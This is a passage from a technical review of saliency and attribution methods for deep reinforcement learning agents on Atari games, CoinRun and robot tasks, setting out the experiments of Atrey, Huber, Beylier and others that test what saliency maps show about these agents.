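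$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s') \,\Vert\, P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The score is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and $K$.

Suppose an agent playing Pong has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for up, down and stay, and chooses up. The table gives made-up logits after four different blurs, with both scores:

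| Blurred object | Logits after blurring | Score of Greydanus and colleagues | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Opponent's paddle | (2, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Score display | (1, 0, −1) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Own paddle | (2, 1, 2) | 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The ball ranks last under the older score but first under SARFA. Blurring the opponent's paddle only swaps the logits of the two actions the agent rejected, and blurring the score display lowers all three logits equally. Neither change affects the probability of moving up.

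SARFA does worse on the row for the agent's own paddle. Blurring the paddle leaves the logit for "up" unchanged but raises the logit for "stay" to the same level. The relevance term is meant to discount such effects, but it lowers the score only from 0.39 to 0.36, because a harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller of its two terms. The softmax also causes a problem for agents that output estimated returns. Doubling every reward would double the estimates and leave the best action unchanged, but it would sharpen the softmax and so change the map.

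Most of the evidence for SARFA comes from chess. In the puzzle study described earlier, players did worst with the maps of Iyer and co-workers, solving 25% of puzzles compared with 57% without a map, although the paper's text describes these maps as marginally better than nothing. Puri and colleagues also had three expert players mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. Measured against their choices, SARFA's ranking scored 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing an unimportant piece from each puzzle did not change the score. For Atari, Puri and colleagues offered only example frames, in which SARFA highlighted smaller areas.

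Huber and colleagues object that agreement with human experts doesn't show that a map reflects the agent's computation. A chess program might choose the experts' move by a method no expert would recognise.

### Five methods on four games

Huber and colleagues therefore compared maps without asking people. They took agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and tested 1,000 screens from each game. Besides SARFA and the blur method, they included three methods from image classification:

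- Occlusion sensitivity covers one small square at a time with a single colour.
- RISE covers many random parts of the screen at once and averages the results.
- LIME divides the screen into segments, deletes various combinations of them and fits a linear model to the agent's responses.

Their main test begins with a screen covered entirely in black or in random pixels. It then uncovers the real frame 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, starting with those that the map ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the agent's output rises early and the area under its curve is large. Huber and colleagues tracked two outputs: the estimated return of the chosen action, divided by its value on the real frame, and that action's advantage, which is its estimated return minus the average over all actions. The first mostly reflects how good the situation is and the second how the chosen action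 compares with the others. To give each method a fair chance, they first tried 4,918 combinations of settings. These are the average areas for Ms. Pac-Man:

| Map | Return, black | Advantage, black | Return, random | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
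| Occlusion, grey squares | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

SARFA was best for the advantage and occlusion was best for the return, and the same was true in Frostbite. In Breakout, LIME did best on most measures. In the black-screen tests, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues barely beat a random map on Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite but did better in the other two games.

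The scores depended largely on how pixels were hidden, both in making the map and in testing it. Occlusion with black squares scored nearly six times as high as a random map when the test also used black, but lower than a random map when the test used random pixels. With grey squares, the order reversed. A map made by hiding pixels one way is therefore of little use for predicting the effect of hiding them another way, even on the same frame.

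Every return curve ends at 1, when the whole frame is visible, so an average of 3.08 means the agent valued partly black screens about three times as highly as the real ones. In Frostbite, the figure for black occlusion was 5.65. The test therefore partly rewards finding pixels that inflate the agent's estimates on screens that never occur in the game. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.2 around the 3.08 average.

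Huber and colleagues conclude that none of these methods can identify in general which region mattered most. Each measures something narrower. For example, in Ms. Pac-Man, where the background is black, SARFA with black circles shows which visible objects affected the choice of action. They advise researchers to choose a specific question first and then tune the method for it, because adjusting settings until the maps look sensible can produce convincing but wrong maps.

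### Newer attribution methods for agents

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct several of these faults by replacing the fixed blur with a second neural network, VisionMask, trained to draw a saliency map for each action. Training rewards a map if the agent still picks the action when it sees only the highlighted pixels, if the remaining pixels leave the agent with no preference, and if the highlighted area is small. On test frames from Super Mario Bros, the agent kept its original action 95.9% of the time when it saw only what VisionMask highlighted, compared with 16.9% for both SARFA and the method of Greydanus and colleagues.

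VisionMask is trained on almost exactly this test and the older methods are not, so the comparison favours it. In a driving simulation, it beat SARFA by only 98.1% to 97.6%. A network trained to bring about an action may also find any pattern of pixels that triggers it, even if those pixels did not matter on the full screen. Zuo and colleagues asked 63 people whether the maps helped them understand the agent, and over 89% agreed, but the study did not compare VisionMask's maps with those from other methods.

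Beylier and colleagues used the existing maps more systematically. They added up the saliency on each object in a fixed set of 50 frames and tracked the totals through training. In Breakout, agents trained with the DQN and QR-DQN algorithms ended with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

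This is unusually good evidence for saliency maps, because saliency totals from ordinary frames matched the agents' behaviour on altered ones. The evidence combines averages over many frames and ten agents per algorithm with a test in which the agents played the game. The same pattern of brick saliency appeared in gradient and perturbation maps. But the test covered only one change to one game, and DQN and QR-DQN have much else in common, including that both learn from a store of past play.

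A different weakness arises when two objects carry the same information. Suppose the agent can locate the ball either by seeing it or from the position of the opponent's paddle. Hiding either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Shapley values avoid this by averaging an object's effect over every possible combination of other visible objects, which would give each half the credit here. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the computation grows exponentially with the number of features, and the 256 patches of an Atari map already have about $10^{77}$ combinations, so practical methods must approximate the values.

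Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (*EXPOSURE*, 2026) train a single network that can act with any part of its input missing, and use it both to choose actions and to compute Shapley values. The network can also attribute the agent's uncertainty about its future reward, separating the part due to missing information from the part due to chance in the game. They tested it on tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper, where they could compare its results with exact Shapley values. These boards are far smaller than an Atari screen, and the method explains an agent built for the purpose, so it doesn't directly help with an existing convolutional policy.

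Older kinds of saliency map are still in use. *STAR* (2026) uses input gradients to check whether a robot's movements depend on the pixels of the object it is supposed to handle. *ARB4WM* (2026) applies occlusion to four agents that control a simulated arm, before and after an attacker makes small changes to the pixels. The two versions of a frame can look identical to a person even though their saliency maps differ. An explanation of one frame therefore may not apply to another that looks the same.

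### Frames the game never draws

In Pong's training frames, the ball is either sharp-edged or absent, never a faint grey smear. Training therefore gave the network no reason to respond sensibly to a smear, and its output depends on how it happens to extend what it learned to an unfamiliar picture. Sarpong and Commey call such a response "extrapolation, not interpretation". They cite earlier work on image classifiers in which damage from unfamiliar inputs could entirely account for a map's apparent accuracy.

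A patch may therefore be bright because the policy uses the information there, or because the blur created an image that disrupts the network's output. A dark patch is also ambiguous, since the network may respond to the smear as it would to a ball. Removing whole objects doesn't solve the problem. Puri and colleagues had to prevent SARFA from removing kings in chess, and they note that in Pong it may remove the paddle, which never happens in a real game.

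Blurring a frame still shows how the network responds to blurred input, which matters directly if the agent might receive blurred images, for instance from a dirty camera. For other purposes, it helps to compare agents. In the hint-pixel experiment, the control agents showed how a network that ignores the hints responds to the same blur.

The choice of filler also affects test scores. When Zuo and colleagues filled the hidden parts of Super Mario Bros with the game's background instead of black, their score on an uncovering test similar to that of Huber and colleagues rose from 51.7% to 67.5%. The game does draw this background, but a level with most of its objects missing is still not a normal screen.

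A more thorough solution is to fill the hidden part with content that could have been there. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) does this for Shapley values. It defines the policy's output on a partly hidden state as an average over the complete states that the policy visits and that match the visible part. For images, this requires a model that can generate realistic frames, and Sarpong and Commey point out that this model needs checking too.

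Realistic filling brings back the problem of correlated objects in another form. Take a Pong policy that responds only to the ball. If we keep just the opponent's paddle and let a good generator fill in the rest of the frame, it will draw the ball nearby, because the ball is usually there, and the policy will act much as it did on the full frame. The paddle then looks important, although the policy ignores it. The generator also learns from states the policy has already visited, so it has no basis for filling in situations that never came up in play.

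## Breakout and Amidar: testing what saliency maps seem to show

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, the editable versions of Atari games described earlier, to test what researchers had inferred from saliency maps. An edited game can draw situations that a generator could only approximate. They moved or altered the objects that the maps highlighted, and the highlighting mostly didn't change as the inferences implied. Based on these tests, they advise treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses.

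### Forty-six claims, three experiments

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed 90 papers to see how others used saliency maps. Each paper cited one of four kinds: gradient maps; perturbation maps, such as the blur method; object maps, made by hiding whole objects; and attention maps, produced by a component built into the agent. Eleven of the papers used maps as evidence about an agent, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers treated a bright area as something the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also explained the agent's behaviour, but only three claims came with an experiment.

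Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the claims, including those about the overfitted Pong agent, the aiming in Space Invaders and the "tunneling mode" in Breakout. The survey lists no experiment for any of the eight. Some of the other claims are hard to test. One is that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest shoots at a diver because it has "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could prove this false.

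The three tested claims needed only simple tests. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they placed an extra pellet beside a route from training. The agent went past without eating it. They also turned a triangular formation of aliens in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and co-workers suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They watched more games and found that it died mainly of suffocation.

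To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

> {concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

In the claim about the Breakout tunnel, the concept is the bricks, the representation is a partly finished tunnel, and the behaviour is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. The claim has separate parts about the saliency map, the network's internals and the agent's play, and any of them can be wrong.

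A researcher who edits the game to test such a claim also has to know what the edit changes. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | adding faint noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | same | reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
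| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | teleporting the player |

The blur used to make a perturbation map is a distortion, because it changes the image but not the ball's position in the game's memory. In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that disturbs more than intended. The same edit can be classified differently depending on the claim being tested. For example, sliding the whole brick wall sideways preserves a tunnel but changes its distance from the ball.

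If a network has learned to represent tunnels, a tunnel should be about equally salient wherever it is, because the network's weights are fixed. Atrey and colleagues tested this prediction with semantics-preserving edits to game frames. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar for 40 million steps with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, then made gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps of the same edited frames. They measured an object's saliency as the average over a box around it.

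### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

In one Breakout frame, the saliency map was bright over a tunnel, a gap in the brick wall. Maps like this led researchers to say that agents aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues reflected the brick pattern horizontally, moving the tunnel to the other side of the screen. In a second version, they also reflected the ball and the paddle, so all three kept their relative positions. The bright patch should have moved with the tunnel, but neither reflected frame reproduced the original saliency pattern.

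They also slid the wall sideways in steps. The tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Its distance from the paddle might have explained this, since the paddle was on the right. But when they moved the ball and paddle to the far left too, the saliency around the tunnel still did not match. They conclude that location confounds the relationship between tunnels and saliency. In ordinary play, a finished tunnel and a bright patch may appear together because both depend on the tunnel's position on the screen.

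This shows that the agent doesn't treat all tunnels alike, but it could still have a tunnel detector. Suppose one channel outputs 1 wherever there is a tunnel, on either side of the screen. The dense layers have separate weights for each position, so the value estimate might multiply that output by 0.9 on the right and by 0.2 on the left. Hiding the tunnel would then change the value by 0.9 or 0.2. The blur method scores saliency as $\tfrac{1}{2}(V - V')^2$, which gives 0.405 on the right and 0.02 on the left. The right tunnel would be about 20 times as bright, although the same channel detects both. The difference in weights could be sensible if the agent scores more through tunnels on the right.

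The claim could therefore be true even if the prediction of equal saliency failed. The reported Breakout results also cover only saliency, although the claim is partly about how the agent acts. Letting the game continue from the edited frames and recording where the agent hit the ball would have directly tested whether it aims at a tunnel that has moved.

### Altering the score in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues were surprised that the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure throughout the game. The agent may have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or it may have used the score as a lookup key. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same route sees the same scores at the same points and could use each score to choose its next move.

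They altered the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- changing it to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it for the whole game at a value from 0 to 200
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

They followed the first 1,000 steps of play and averaged over 50 samples. The alterations reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because it died early. Yet the saliency of the display followed nearly the same course as in unaltered games. For each alteration, they then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency:

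| Altered display | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Decreasing | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even the largest of these correlations, 0.286, means that one quantity accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. The paper's text describes the object-map correlations as insignificant in all cases but one, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values mean little, because they appear to treat 1,000 successive moments of play as independent observations. The small size of the correlations better supports the conclusion that saliency on the display is a poor guide to how much a change to the display will hurt the agent.

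Changing the display changed how well the agent played, so the agent did depend on the score, as the bright patch in the saliency maps suggested. But the maps could not show what the agent used the score for. An agent that reads the wrong number and walks into an enemy may depend on the display just as much as one that reads the right number and survives, which may be why saliency was similar in the two cases. The experiment also did not settle whether the agent used the score as a lookup key. A score of 3,000 on an untouched board never occurs in ordinary play, and this unfamiliar combination might disrupt the network for other reasons.

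### Moving the enemies

When Atrey and colleagues watched the maps, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. This would suggest that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. They first tested this impression on 1,000 frames of ordinary play. For the object maps, the correlation between distance and saliency had no consistent direction, ranging from −0.298 to 0.119 across the five enemies. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. If distance mattered, enemies should have been more salient when closer, but the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none differed significantly from zero.

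The perturbation maps gave a slightly different result, although the paper's main text reports no correlation for them either. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the pattern disappeared for four and weakened to −0.13 for the fifth. A viewer of these maps would therefore have noticed a real pattern, but distance itself caused little or none of it. Something that varies with distance in ordinary play, perhaps the enemy's place in the maze, may have caused the rest.

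None of this shows that the agent ignores enemies, because a network could react equally strongly to an enemy at every distance and still avoid it. The experiment did not measure whether the agent avoided the enemies that had moved.

### How far the verdict reaches

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory tool", and that nobody should rely on them to show how concepts cause behaviour. Their paper remains the standard reference, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* refers readers to it for a detailed analysis.

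The experiments cover only two deterministic games and agents trained with one algorithm. The researchers chose their three hypotheses by looking for atypical, interesting or popular behaviours, so we can't infer from three failures how often such claims fail in general. Unlike the agents of Greydanus and colleagues, these agents had no memory. Atrey and colleagues warn that their own method would work poorly for repeated edits on agents with memory. The tunnel test therefore casts doubt on the "tunneling mode" but doesn't refute it for the agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied.

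But the main argument requires only that a map can fit an explanation that turns out to be wrong, whether or not a concept should be equally salient everywhere. Pong provides a clear example. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes Pong agents whose maps highlight the ball and both paddles. The maps suggest that the agents watch the ball and try to get it past the opponent. As noted earlier, though, an agent could instead infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

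To find out which the agents relied on, Delfosse and colleagues changed the game's memory so that the opponent stood still after returning the ball. Agents trained with the PPO algorithm averaged 16.0 in the original game but −12.6 in the altered one, where random play scores about −20. The altered game is no harder, since agents trained on it reached 18.1 and human players did about as well as on the original. Earlier work had found that hiding the opponent also left agents unable to catch the ball.

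The maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, but they might have looked the same for an agent that tracks the ball and only monitors the opponent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue that only a change to the environment can clearly expose a shortcut such as relying on the paddle. They tested agents on altered versions of 17 games, most of them simpler than the originals, and the average score dropped for every algorithm.

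When researchers can't edit a game's state, they can sometimes use a trained network to generate the altered frame instead. For example, *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) generates a frame similar to the original on which the agent would have chosen a different action. But this too explains only one decision.

### Saliency totals for each object

Beylier and colleagues give the fullest reply. They accept the need for experiments but blame much of the problem on researchers who look at a few frames from a fully trained agent and invent an explanation that fits them. They propose using the per-object totals described earlier instead.

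Some earlier studies had tried to measure saliency systematically. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) compared agents' saliency maps with where human experts looked. The maps matched human gaze more closely as agents improved, but a close match does not show that an agent uses the information in the same way people do.

Beylier and colleagues mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. This method takes the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. Suppose three inputs contribute 1, 1 and −0.5 to a unit. The rule they use for games counts only positive contributions, so the first two inputs get half of the unit's relevance each and the third gets nothing. The profile for an object $o$ is then

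$$h(o) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

The first sum runs over $N = 50$ screens $x$, each a stack of four frames. The set $S$ contains the units in the last hidden layer that together carry 90% of the relevance, and $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ to the output. The term $R_p^{(k)}$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to that unit, and $P_o$ contains the pixels of the object. The formula adds up the relevance of the object's pixels, gives more weight to the units that matter more to the output, and averages over the screens.

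All the profiles use the same 50 screens, regardless of the agent or stage of training, so differences between profiles can't come from the screens. The screens come from A2C agents, half of them untrained, and each shows all the objects without overlap. A DQN agent's profile therefore describes its response to screens that other agents reached. When Beylier and colleagues instead collected fresh screens for each Breakout agent, some values during training changed, but the final pattern did not.

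### Bricks and replay buffers

In Breakout, saliency first shifted from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle in agents trained with all four algorithms, before their performance noticeably improved. In the DQN and QR-DQN agents, it later shifted back to the bricks and ended at the 60% mentioned earlier, while in the A2C and PPO agents it stayed near 20%. Final scores didn't reflect this split, since the QR-DQN agents finished at about 400 points, like the A2C and PPO agents, and only the DQN agents lagged, at about 200.

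The recolouring test described earlier showed that the difference mattered, because only the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed when the bricks changed colour. The control changes to the score display and the wall above the bricks altered a similar number of pixels, so the size of the change can't explain the failures.

DQN and QR-DQN also both use a replay buffer, the store of past play, so this comparison alone doesn't show that heavy reliance on the bricks caused the failures. Beylier and colleagues partly addressed this by training DQN and QR-DQN agents with buffers holding between 100 and a million steps. Large buffers raised the bricks' share of saliency from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with altered bricks.

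Here the saliency and the vulnerability changed together within a single algorithm, which is better evidence than a comparison between algorithms. The evidence still rests on three agents per buffer size, and a small buffer may affect robustness in ways unrelated to the bricks. The effect on robustness was also weaker for QR-DQN, where the researchers suspect other factors contribute.

In Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, as in Breakout, agents trained with the same algorithm had similar profiles, and agents trained with different algorithms had dissimilar ones. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), the four games scored between 0.80 and 0.93. The colour test covered only Breakout, however, so it isn't known whether the profiles in the other three games point to real weaknesses.

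### What changes with the saliency method

The brick pattern also appeared with the three other methods that Beylier and colleagues tried: the gradient and blur maps, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the screen. Because the plain gradient shows the pattern too, it is less likely to be a product of LRP's rule, which discards negative contributions. That was a concern because guided backpropagation does something similar and did badly in the randomisation tests described earlier.

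The percentages are less dependable. SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share for A2C and PPO than the other methods did, possibly because its noisy maps spread saliency from the ball or the score into the wall. In a custom version of Pong, LRP placed most of its relevance on the objects, while the other three methods placed more than 60% of theirs on the background. Beylier and colleagues count this in LRP's favour because they want to study objects. But a map that concentrates on objects isn't necessarily more accurate, since a network may also respond to the background.

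The three alternative methods also start from the last hidden layer instead of the action scores. They therefore measure what affects the network's internal features, whether or not those features affect the chosen action. In A2C and PPO agents, the policy and the value function share that layer, so the maps can't distinguish what matters to the policy from what matters to the value function.

An object's size also affects its total, because the formula adds up relevance over the object's pixels. A large object such as the brick wall therefore tends to get a larger total than the ball. In an experiment with Pong, doubling the size of the ball increased its share even in untrained networks. So a share of 60% for the bricks and a smaller one for the ball doesn't show that the bricks matter more to the agent. The size effect doesn't undermine the comparison between DQN and A2C, because the wall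 was equally large for both.

### Pong with two balls

A second study by the same group asked whether saliency matches an agent's preferences. Beylier and colleagues wrote three versions of Pong:

- In the first, there is one ball and the usual reward.
- In the second, an extra ball bounces around but earns nothing.
- In the third, the extra ball passes through the opponent's paddle, and the agent gains a point for returning it and loses one for missing it. The ordinary ball still earns its usual reward.

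They trained 50 A2C agents on each version. The ordinary ball was more salient than the extra ball in the first two versions, but less salient in the third. The extra ball still had some saliency for agents in the second version, although it had never earned them any reward.

In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) then made 20 agents from each version choose between the two balls. They generated 100 pairs of trajectories in which both balls reach the agent's side at the same moment, farther apart than the length of the paddle, so the agent can return only one. On average, agents went for the ball with greater saliency. Agents from the second version sometimes went for the worthless ball, which fits the saliency they still gave it. The pattern was the same in new agents trained with the balls'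 colours swapped, so a preference for one colour doesn't explain it.

The behavioural check is well designed because the agents' choices don't depend on any saliency method. But the maps contribute less to the result than they may seem to, because anyone who knew the rules could have predicted without a map that agents rewarded for returning the extra ball would go for it. The second version is more informative. The rules would lead one to expect agents to ignore the extra ball, but the profile correctly suggested that they don't.

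A third study went beyond games, using simulated arms that press coloured buttons. The agents saw the scene and sensed the positions and forces of their joints. When the buttons stayed in place, agents could learn to press them from joint position alone. Moving the buttons during training increased their saliency, as expected. The increase was statistically significant with LRP ($p = 0.009$). Plain gradients also showed an increase, but it was not significant, so the methods agreed less clearly here than they had on the bricks.

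### From fifty screens to the next one

A developer comparing two agents with equal scores could use such profiles to look for weaknesses. If an object receives an unusually large share of saliency, the developer could change its appearance and see whether the agent still plays well. The profile helps narrow down which objects to test, but the evidence of a weakness comes from the experiment.

A profile doesn't predict how the agent will respond to a particular new screen. An average of 60% on the bricks could mean 60% on each of the 50 screens, or 100% on 30 of them and 0% on the other 20. Two agents that differed in this way would have the same profile, but on the next screen one might depend on the bricks and the other might not.

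The profile also doesn't identify which changes will make an agent fail. Bricks disappear throughout every game of Breakout, and the DQN agents coped with that because it happened in training, but they failed when the bricks changed colour. A high total for the bricks is consistent with both results, so the researchers had to choose a change and test it.

Beylier and colleagues (final version 2026) acknowledge several of these limits. The choice of saliency method somewhat affects the profile, and they recommend using profiles for narrow, well-defined questions and checking them against behaviour. When they changed the size or speed of objects, they could not fully separate real changes in an agent's strategy from side effects of the measurement.

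Someone also has to choose in advance what counts as an object, and that choice can bias the result. Relations such as distance and speed are much harder to label than the pixels of a ball or brick. Two of the claims Atrey and colleagues tested concern such relations: a gap between bricks that the ball could pass through, and the distance between an enemy and the player. A profile could show that an agent depends on the enemies, but not whether the network computes how far away they are.

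## CoinRun: the objects a platform-game agent detects

To build a saliency profile, someone must first list the objects in the game. In 2020, researchers looked for such a list inside the network. They trained an agent on the platform game CoinRun and divided its value estimate among the activations of one hidden layer. A few channels stood out, and most responded to recognisable things such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies. The researchers then edited the weights to blind the agent to some of these objects and counted how often it failed on 10,000 levels.

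### The game and a simplified network

A CoinRun level runs from left to right and ends at a coin. On the way, the agent has to avoid stationary buzzsaws, moving enemies and pits of lava. A program lays out every level at random, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes.

The agent always appears in the centre of the 64 by 64 pixel frame. Two small squares in the top left corner show its velocity. The left square ranges from black at full speed left to white at full speed right, and the right square shows vertical movement in the same way. Since a single frame shows how the agent is moving, the researchers could use a network without memory and explain one frame at a time.

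The coin is the only source of reward, so the value function estimates the probability that the agent will finish the level, reduced slightly for the time it will take. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, an agent certain to reach a coin 50 steps away should output about 0.95.

The researchers trained the network for around 2 billion steps with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm. They began with IMPALA, a convolutional design widely used for such games, and simplified it to make it easier to interpret:

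- They used 5 convolutional layers instead of 12, and more dense layers.
- They removed the shortcuts that let information skip layers, so everything has to pass through every layer.
- They made the pooling blocks stop overlapping, because overlaps leave a grid pattern in the gradients.
- They replaced max pooling with L2 pooling, which combines the squares of all the values in a block, so that the gradient changes more smoothly.

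The first convolutional layer has 16 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, and the other four have 32 filters of 5 by 5. Pooling follows every convolutional layer except the second. Dense layers of 256 and 512 units then lead to ten outputs, one for the value and nine for the action logits. Three of the nine actions do nothing.

Cutting the number of convolutional layers seemed to matter most. It concentrated the object detectors in the third layer, where each activation depends on a 24-by-24-pixel patch. In the deeper network, the detectors were spread over several layers and mixed with features that were harder to interpret. The findings below therefore describe a network designed to be easy to interpret, and the standard architecture may be harder to interpret. Other researchers later reused the reduced architecture for an agent that plays Heist.

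### Dividing the value among hidden activations

Integrated gradients can divide an output among hidden activations as well as pixels. Let $A(x)$ be the activations of the third layer on frame $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The attribution is

$$\mathrm{attr}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

The baseline is a layer with every activation at zero, instead of a black image, and the path is a straight line from this baseline to the layer's actual activations.

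To see what the scores add up to, define $g(\alpha) = F(\alpha A(x))$. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all activations of $A_i(x)$ times the derivative of $F$ with respect to activation $i$. Integrating both sides gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{attr}_i(x) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = V(x) - F(0)$$

The scores thus divide up the difference between the value on this frame and $F(0)$, the value the network would output if every activation in the third layer were zero. The researchers found that $F(0)$ was of the same order as the average value, so zero was a reasonable baseline. They called positive scores "good news" and negative scores "bad news".

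Suppose the layer had only two activations, $c$ for a coin and $b$ for a buzzsaw, and the rest of the network computed $F = 0.8 + 0.1c - 0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b - 0.5)$. On a frame with $c = b = 1$, the value is 0.8, the same as $F(0)$. The coin's score is +0.1. The buzzsaw's score is −0.1, because the derivative of $F$ with respect to $b$ is 0 on the first half of the path and −0.2 on the second. The two scores sum to zero, which matches the unchanged value. Simply multiplying each activation by its gradient on the actual frame would give the buzzsaw −0.2, and the scores would sum to −0.1 even though the value had not fallen.

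The researchers approximated the integral with ten points, from $\alpha = 0.1$ to $\alpha = 1$, so the sum is only approximately right. The path also passes through states where every detector is at, say, 30% of its strength, and few real frames would produce these. Since the scores are complete and linear, the impossibility theorem described earlier applies to them, so a negative score for a buzzsaw does not guarantee that a slightly stronger buzzsaw signal would lower the value further.

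### From 32 channels to a few detectors

The third layer outputs 32 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, which means 32,768 scores per frame. To condense them, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF. They sampled a few thousand frames from play, computed the attributions and stacked them into a matrix $M$ with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. NMF then looks for two much smaller matrices whose product is close to the original:

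$$M \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\ H \ge 0$$

Each row of $H$ is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of channels, and $W$ gives the strength of each direction at each position. Because no entry is negative, directions can add to one another but cannot cancel, which tends to produce separate parts.

Attributions can be negative, so the researchers split each row into its positive and negative parts. For example, (0.03, −0.02) becomes (0.03, 0) and (0, 0.02). Both parts go into the matrix, so a single direction can represent a detector whose effect is sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

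The researchers also applied NMF to the activations. With both activations and attributions, most directions were close to a single channel, so NMF mostly selected channels and mixed them little. Using attributions worked better when the researchers wanted only a few directions. For example, a channel that responds strongly to the edges of platforms has large activations but small attributions if the value hardly depends on those edges. With four directions, attribution-based NMF picked out buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixture of the agent and enemies moving right.

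NMF does not use each row's position on the grid, but the scores keep their positions. The researchers could therefore give each direction a colour and draw it over the frame, showing positive and negative scores separately. On one frame, the ten largest scores by absolute value made up more than 80% of the absolute total. The researchers had to spread these scores over neighbouring positions to make the picture readable.

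### Clouds of colour

Researchers must label a direction before they can use it to explain anything. They usually find a label by synthesising an image that activates the direction strongly. This works well for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For the CoinRun network, it produced featureless clouds of colour in every layer except the first, which responds to the pixels directly.

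The researchers tried many remedies, but none noticeably improved the pictures. They varied how far the image was randomly shifted between steps, to rule out patterns that work only in one exact place. Because the clouds tended towards pure colours such as black, white and magenta, they also penalised large first-layer activations, which shrank the area of pure colour but did not reveal any objects. They maximised NMF directions instead of single channels, and tried exaggerating the activations of a real frame. They also retrained the agent with randomly generated artwork, with noise added to the screen, and briefly with images altered to mislead it.

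They suspect that CoinRun requires little visual ability. The game has only a few kinds of object, each drawn similarly, so a network can recognise a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of coloured pixels. This shortcut is reliable on game frames, but synthesis searches all possible images, most of which look nothing like the game. The network may therefore respond strongly to patterns that mean nothing to a person. The failure of synthesis is an early sign that a detector's label applies only to frames like those from training.

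### Examples chosen from play

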